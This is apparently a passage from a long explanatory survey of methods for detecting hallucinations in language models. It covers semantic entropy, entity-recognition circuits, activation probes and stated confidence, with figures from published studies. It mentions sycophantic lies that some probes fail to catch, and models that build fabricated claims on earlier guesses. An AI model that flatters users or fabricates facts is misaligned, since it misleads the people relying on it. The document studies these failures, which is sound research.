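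A Spanish system called NaIA-RD checks image quality and detects retinopathy in a programme run by general practitioners. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a before-and-after study of the system with more than 42,000 patients. The doctors detected more retinopathy with the system's help, and their specificity remained high. Because a doctor is already part of the process, a rejected image does not automatically send the patient to another clinic.

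Mammography systems have also been tested in clinical studies. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* reports that Google's system found a larger share of cancers than the first human reader did, with statistically equivalent specificity. This is evidence only about the base model. A rule for deferring cases to clinicians needs its own trial, in which clinicians read the deferred cases.

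Programmes can also send doctors more than the rejected images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes an English evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes, which showed that automated systems could cost-effectively replace the first human readers. People would still assess every case the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it cleared. The random sample would let a programme estimate how many diseased cases the software had missed. If reviewers checked 1,000 of 10,000 cleared cases and found five with disease, the programme would expect about 50 among all 10,000.

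## Semantic entropy: rejecting answers that change when the question is asked again

A monitor can put the same question to a language model several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers may differ. If it gives the same year for an event in all ten attempts, it has probably learned that year, but if it gives several different years, it is probably guessing. Semantic entropy is a score for how much the answers vary in meaning.

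Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, from a 2023 version by three of the same researchers. Hallucinations are fluent but false or unsupported statements, and the method targets one type, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick the words. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

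### Why word probabilities mislead

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Unlike an image classifier's softmax score, which applies to a whole category, this probability applies to only one wording of an answer. For example, the model divides its probability for the same correct answer among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

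The usual measure of how widely probability is spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p · ln p, summing over all possible outcomes.

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. Suppose a model always answers "Paris" to one question but is equally likely to use any of four wordings. The entropy over wordings is ln 4, or 1.39. On another question, the model answers 1912 half the time and 1915 the other half, always as a bare year. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, so by this measure the model is more certain of the guess than of the known fact.

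Sentence length distorts the probabilities too. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 20-token answer only 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, though they acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes the same problem at the level of a single token, where high entropy can come from several different answers or from several spellings of one, such as "St" and "Saint".

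### Calculating semantic entropy

The method groups answers by meaning before it calculates the entropy:

1. Have the model answer the question ten times at an ordinary level of randomness. Generate one more answer at a very low level, which favours the most probable words. This is the answer that the monitor will deliver or reject.
2. Put two of the ten answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge this.
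3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.
5. Reject the answer if the entropy is above a threshold.

The judge in step 2 also receives the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." If the model's probabilities are unavailable, step 3 can use each group's share of the ten answers instead. This "discrete" version performed about as well in the tests.

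Suppose a model says in seven of its ten answers that a bridge opened in 1932, in two that it opened in 1934 and in one that it opened in 1928. The discrete version gives

−(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. The table shows what a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would do with these and other groupings.

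| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Deliver |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | Deliver |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | Reject |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | Reject |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | Reject |

The 7–2–1 split has higher entropy than an even split between two answers, even though its most common answer has more support (70% rather than 50%). A monitor that counts how many other answers agree with the best one, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did for conformal abstention, would rank the 7–2–1 split as more reliable.

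The result also depends on how the method groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### The 2024 results

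Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Four sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and school arithmetic, and the fifth came from real Google searches. Some questions came with passages containing the answer. The researchers removed these passages because the models otherwise made too few errors to study. GPT-4 marked each answer against a reference answer.

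| Score | How it works | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Measures how widely the meanings of ten answers vary | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Measures how widely the wordings vary | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | Trains a simple classifier on the model's internal state to predict errors | 0.687 |

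The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with larger models, so its disadvantage might shrink. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples. An operator still needs some labelled answers, though, to choose a threshold for a target error rate.

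The test counted every kind of error, including those that semantic entropy isn't designed to catch. Embedding regression can learn to spot other kinds of error but still did worse than semantic entropy, so Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up a large part of the errors. The inference is plausible but indirect, since embedding regression had only 400 training questions per collection and may have been a weak classifier.

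These models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how many errors the method would catch in a current model. Researchers still use the method as a standard point of comparison, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography contains many claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. To check them separately, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into claims. For each claim, the model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might be about the person's family when the original was about their career. The original model then answered each question three times. For each question, they calculated the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and then averaged the six values.

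In a test of semantic entropy, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims by how likely they were to be true better than P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better once more than 20% of the claims were rejected.

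For this test, the researchers relaxed the grouping rule to count two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and they didn't contradict each other. This rule would have grouped "1998" with "1 October 1998." Most of the remaining errors came from the questions, which sometimes weren't about the claim's main point. The check also takes a lot of computation, since it requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims.

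### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0 and the monitor delivers the answer. This can happen when the training data contains a common misconception or the model makes a systematic reasoning mistake. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they generated 15 answers besides the model's main one. If the main answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the AUROC for trivia questions.

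| Model | Errors that varied | Errors that the model repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.91 | 0.45 |

On science questions, the AUROC for repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Scores around or below 0.5 are expected because a repeated error has an entropy close to 0. A right answer can't have a much lower entropy, and one that varies slightly looks less certain than the error. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because repeated errors would be among the last answers the monitor rejected.

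Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones on a set of questions, and a larger model makes 50 and 100. The larger model is more accurate, but even if semantic entropy caught every varying error, it would catch only a third of that model's errors, compared with 75% of the small model's.

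Asking a different model may reveal some of these errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave a wrong answer.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rewording the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under at least one rewording, which it calls "semantic illusions", from those that persist under all of them, which it calls "confabulations". The second label conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' use of "confabulation" for errors that change easily. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time to the original wording but the right answer to another, a monitor that compares the two will detect the disagreement. It will still miss an error that stays the same under every wording.

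### Fabrications that follow one another

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy flags these later false claims as strongly as the first.

Four models from the Qwen3 family wrote long answers to factual prompts on 401 topics. Claude, with web search, split the answers into claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim with the unbroken run of unsupported claims that followed it. To score a claim, Chakrabarti took 25 answers by the same model to the same prompt. A smaller language model judged whether each answer entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The semantic entropy was the entropy over these three groups.

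| Model | Entropy, first unsupported claim | Entropy, later ones in the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the monitor's signal was weaker for the larger group of fabrications.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model builds on its own guesses. Suppose a model writing a biography is unsure whether someone grew up in Leeds or York. Once it writes "Leeds", that becomes part of the text it continues, and a school in Leeds becomes a natural next detail. The model's uncertainty about its next word drops, although the claim rests on a guess.

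To study this, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = ln p_model(x) − ln p_oracle(x).

The average of its square, weighted by how likely the model is to choose each token, has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk". It is large when the model overrates some possible tokens much more than others. Calculating it requires the oracle's probabilities, so a monitor with access only to the model's own outputs cannot measure it directly. After the first unsupported claim began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell halfway back to its usual level in less than one token, while the risk took three to five tokens to do so.

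Two further findings support the idea that fabrications lead to more fabrications. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3 8B's next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. Harder subjects within an answer could explain some of this difference, so Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing. Where a model strongly underrated the oracle's preferred token, a program adjusted the model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models from three families, including a drop from 34.6% to 12.8% for Qwen3 8B. Four of the six tests used only about 20 answers each, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs the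 stronger model to run throughout, so Chakrabarti presents the reduction as an upper limit.

The evidence that fabrications compound is stronger than the evidence that commitment causes the drop in semantic entropy. The 25 comparison answers each started again from the prompt, so they didn't contain the original guess. If none of them mentioned a school in Leeds, all 25 would be grouped as "neither" and the entropy would be 0, even though the omission is a reason to doubt the claim. Later details may be especially likely to be left out in this way. The claim-by-claim method of Farquhar and colleagues reduces the problem by asking directly about each detail. Chakrabarti also reports entropy only for unsupported claims. If entropy falls just as much for supported claims later in an answer, the monitor might still rank the two kinds correctly.

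### The cost of repeated sampling

Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating the original, and the monitor then has to compare their meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, so ten answers need between nine comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ. Each comparison checks entailment in both directions.

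The extra compute is hardest to justify for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) puts the compute for sampling methods at 10–20 times that of a single answer. If one answer takes 5,000 tokens, sampling ten more adds 50,000.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a way to use fewer samples. The method updates an estimate of the semantic entropy after each answer and stops when the estimate is precise enough, so questions with unclear results get more samples. It also uses the probability of each answer, which makes even one sample informative. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05. The discrete version of semantic entropy would be 0 after one sample, whatever the answer was. The new method matched the AUROC of the original with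 59% as many samples.

Other methods avoid repeated sampling when the system is in use. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) does the sampling during training, when a model learns to predict how the meanings of its answers are distributed. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) also describes trained probes that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state in one pass. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calculates an uncertainty score with a single backward pass, the calculation normally used to adjust a network during training. Excluding the time to generate the original answer, this was 46–107 times faster than the methods it was compared with, which sample further answers.

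### Deciding without running the language model

A system from TU Dresden decides whether to reject without using the language model at all. *Abstention is all you need* (2025) presents it as a response to the high cost of running these models. The system needs no access to the language model's internal state and no changes to its training. Its developers compared amounts of training data, types of model and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and report better results than earlier methods.

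This avoids generating the extra answers and, if the monitor decides before the model answers, avoids generating an answer that would be rejected. But the monitor cannot observe whether the model's answers to a particular question vary, which is the evidence semantic entropy relies on. It has to learn from past examples which questions the model tends to get wrong, and it may barely distinguish two questions even if the model can answer only one correctly. An operator needs labelled examples to train it, and probably new ones whenever the language model changes. The monitor may also be less reliable on unfamiliar questions, as was the embedding regression that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

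Learning from examples has one advantage over measuring agreement, which is that it can catch a misconception the language model repeats every time. If the examples include that misconception, their labels mark the answers as wrong, and the monitor can learn to reject similar questions.

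## Signals inside language models: the "can't answer" circuit and trained probes

Semantic entropy estimates a model's uncertainty from ten finished answers. The model also computes many intermediate numbers for every word, and some of them indicate whether an answer is likely to be right. A monitor that uses these numbers needs only one answer, and can sometimes work before the model has written anything.

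### Activations and features

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each list contains 2,304 numbers. The activations in the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent more concepts than they have activations to store them in. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a particular basketball player. To find them, they train a second network to reconstruct the activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. They then label each feature by reading texts in which it is active.

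*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For a given prompt, the researchers traced how features influenced each other and led to the answer. The traces come from an approximate copy of the model, so they are only hypotheses about the model itself. To test them, the researchers strengthened or weakened features in the real model and observed how its answers changed.

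### The "can't answer" circuit

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A model learns to make plausible guesses when it is first trained to continue text, and its later training as an assistant discourages such guesses.

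Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that lead to the apology. Features active in any user-assistant conversation switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. A name also activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the effect. If the question is about Michael Jordan, however, features related to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball".

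| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives a reply such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | The model does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | The model invents an answer instead of declining |
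| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known" features | The model eventually declines instead of inventing an answer |

Most of these results support the proposed circuit, but activating the "unknown name" features did not have the expected effect of making the model more likely to decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal values to get interesting effects. They conclude that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

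The circuit failed on the question about Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Without any intervention, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model had learned his name but not the title of a paper he wrote. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the "known answer" features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer.

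### Entity recognition in other models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar features in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features active for one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

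In a test with 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The feature also weakened the attention that later parts of the model give to an entity's name when looking up facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the version of the model without chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism for recognizing entities.

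These studies don't establish that other models work the same way. The effects on refusals were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model. Lindsey and colleagues studied only one Claude model, and they chose their examples from the prompts their method could explain, about a quarter of those they tried.

A model can also detect an unknown entity without declining to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated made-up entities from real ones, but this direction pushed the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model tended most strongly to begin copying the name. Even then, a separate program could use the signal to reject the answer.

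### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights (the weight vector) and b is a constant. Researchers collect outputs that they have labelled as right or wrong and adjust w and b until the wrong ones tend to get high scores. The monitor then rejects outputs that score above a threshold.

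Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training produced the weights (0.8, 1.0, 0.5) and a constant of −1. A token with activations (1.2, −0.5, 2.0) has a total of 0.96 − 0.5 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.46, which gives a score of 0.61. A second token with activations (0.2, −1.0, 0.6) has a total of −1.54 and a score of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would flag only the first token.

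The probe does not change the model and, like Gupta's threshold for IT tickets, uses only evidence from inside the model. It can use any pattern that correlates with errors in its training examples, even if the model does not use that pattern itself.

### Flagging invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details in a model's writing. The probe scores each token as the model produces it, with almost no extra computation. Each detail gets the highest score among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

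To get labelled examples, the researchers had models write long answers about general topics, famous people, academic citations and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia. The labelling process caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labelling mistakes affect both the training and the test results.

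They tested five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. Besides linear probes, they trained LoRA probes, which add small sets of trainable weights to the model's layers so that its activations reveal errors more clearly. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
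| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe's advantage was less consistent for Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scored far higher than semantic entropy on long answers, but about the same on trivia (0.92 and 0.91) and mathematics (0.85 for both). For long answers, the researchers calculated semantic entropy by having the model continue the text ten times from just before each detail. They did not test the claim-by-claim method of Farquhar and colleagues, which might have done better.

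On long factual answers, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of the invented details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. In an answer with 10 invented details and 90 correct ones, the probe would flag about seven of the invented details and nine of the correct ones.

LoRA probes can also damage the model. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4% when the researchers trained the probe without restrictions. When they added a strong penalty for changing the model's output probabilities, the score was 71.2% and the probe's AUROC was still 0.89.

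### Making the model abstain

Obeso and colleagues then used LoRA probes, trained with this penalty, to make the models abstain. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and returned a reply such as "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table shows their results converted to answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right, without probe | Wrong, without probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
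|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 81 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 549 | 96 | 95 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 240 | 29 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 544 | 21 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 750 | 13 | 99 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. Half of the remaining answers were wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B answered so few questions correctly that almost nine in ten of the answers that passed the probe were wrong. The researchers consider the loss of correct answers too high for practical use.

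Instead of declining to answer, a model can learn to retract or correct its doubtful claims. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to do this by using probe scores as a reward. The training reduced hallucinations by 58% when the system also generated 32 candidates and picked the best, but this brings back the extra computation of repeated sampling.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

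The probes above need examples that someone has marked as right or wrong. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided this requirement by training linear probes to predict semantic entropy, which a program can calculate without knowing the correct answers. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations for one answer and calculated the semantic entropy of ten others. They then trained the probe to distinguish high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones. Once trained, the probe needs the activations from only one answer.

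A version of the probe that used only the activations for the question worked almost as well. A system using this version could abstain before generating any of its answer.

To check that the probe was measuring uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

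The researchers compared these probes with ordinary ones trained on right and wrong answers. On questions from the same collections as the training examples, both types detected errors about equally well. On new collections, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model. This may be because uncertainty is a property of the model, while whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside it. The semantic entropy probes were still less accurate than semantic entropy calculated from ten answers. Like semantic entropy itself, they probably miss errors that a model repeats every time.

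### Transfer to new subjects

Probes often do much worse on questions unlike those in their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), a study from Samsung's AI research centre in Warsaw, found that every method it tested performed close to chance on new kinds of data.

One reason is that a probe can learn a shortcut. If wrong answers in the training set tend to be longer than right ones, the probe may learn to detect length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), Bhandari, M R and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. They balanced the examples so that the answer's length or style gave no clue to the label. To do well, the probe had to combine the added word with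 information about whether the answer was correct.

The researchers trained probes on one collection of trivia questions and tested them on two others. For Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.77 on the original collection to 0.65 and 0.54 on the new ones. A probe trained on the balanced examples scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65. Across three small models, the probes trained on balanced examples did better than the ordinary ones in five of six tests on new collections, though their AUROC in those six tests was only 0.57 to 0.74. The two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so balancing may not account for all of the improvement.

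A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". Some probes from early layers were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, which means they consistently mistook true statements for false ones and vice versa. Probes from middle layers did much better.

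Varied training data helps probes work across different kinds of text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on some kinds of true and false statement worked on others but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them. Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes only on long answers and others only on trivia. The long-answer probes did nearly as well on trivia as the trivia probes, but the trivia probes were about 0.10 worse on long answers. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models in English and Arabic and found that transfer between the two languages was feasible for some of them, including Phi4-mini and Ministral.

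### Transfer to new models

A probe's weights are specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of probe, including semantic entropy probes, on models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The probes worked well on their own models, but their AUROC dropped close to 0.5 when the researchers applied the same weights to another model's activations. The three models' lists of activations were the same length, but a given position can mean something different in each model.

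An operator who upgrades to a new model therefore normally has to collect new labels and retrain the probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) explores using unlabelled text to adapt the probe to the new model instead. The simplest probes, which use only the difference between the average activations of the two classes, transferred best.

A probe can judge another model's output if its own model processes the finished text. When Obeso and colleagues did this with LoRA probes for their five models, the AUROC was usually within 0.02–0.04 of the result for the probe's own model. Running the second model takes extra compute, but the monitor doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also found that this approach could check answers against source documents without the original model's activations.

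The model a probe runs on still needs to be capable enough to judge the text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that probes on smaller models generally did worse when they checked answers from stronger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model may correctly state facts that the smaller one never learned. A probe on the smaller model could then raise a false alarm because the fact is unfamiliar.

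### Falsehood or unfamiliarity

A probe that detects unfamiliar subjects would catch many errors, because models often guess about people and places they know little about. But it would miss false statements about familiar ones. For example, a model may have learned a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago. The association helps if the question is where Obama studied or worked, but can produce a false answer if the question is where he was born. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested for this problem with 12,293 short factual prompts.

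To find errors of this kind, the researchers blocked the connection between the subject's name and the point where the model gives its answer. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", and they called the rest "unassociated". They then tested how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

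| Signal | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Llama 3 8B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. Their method makes some of the difference between associated and unassociated errors likely, since it defines associated errors by how closely the model's processing resembles that for correct answers. But the subject's popularity, which was measured by Wikipedia page views and so doesn't depend on the model's processing, also predicted unassociated errors well and was useless for associated ones.

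Other evidence suggests that probes detect more than unfamiliarity. An AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors is poor but better than chance. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on invented names and dates, yet the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, where the familiarity of a name should matter little. They warn that their method may miss false relationships between real people, places or dates, because no single detail is invented. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a small study of Polish language models, found that a measure of how widely activations were spread detected familiar names but not reliable answers. A trained probe did better, but the test had only 42 examples.

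Associated errors are more common for popular subjects. They made up about 1% of Llama 3 8B's errors on the least popular subjects and nearly 30% on the most popular. A monitor tested mainly on obscure subjects could therefore seem more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

Training the model itself to decline has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about as often as it refused prompts it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

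## Stated confidence: asking a model to flag its own mistakes as it reasons

Anyone who can send a prompt can ask a model how confident it is, whereas a probe needs the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely share. If the reply were informative, a monitor could compare it with a threshold. During a long solution, the monitor could also stop the model or send it back to an earlier step as soon as its stated confidence fell.

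### Early evidence that models can judge their answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic tested an early form of this idea on models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then gave it the question and its answer in a second prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its next token. Farquhar and colleagues later compared this score with semantic entropy.

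For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. With no examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and most values were near 0.5, but adding 20 worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped, especially on questions with short answers. All the models judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own.

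Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They made the training labels by sampling 30 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. When trained on trivia alone, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on school math word problems.

Both scores come from calculated probabilities and apply to a whole question or a finished answer. A program that supervises a model while it works usually has to rely on a confidence percentage that the model writes in its text partway through a solution.

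### Confidence at the first error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence falls when it makes a mistake. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step alone and another for their confidence that every step so far was correct (the "on-track" figure).

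Theron kept only attempts in the right format, and only problems that a model solved in 15–85% of those attempts, which excluded problems that were too hard for the model. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each of the remaining 3,873 attempts. It had a reference solution but could not see the model's stated percentages. In a check against human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and found no error in 97 of 100 correct ones. It found errors in 2,017 of the attempts that Theron analysed.

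| Model | Average step confidence at the first error | On-track figure fell by 10 points or more at the error | Same fall at comparable correct steps | Within-position AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

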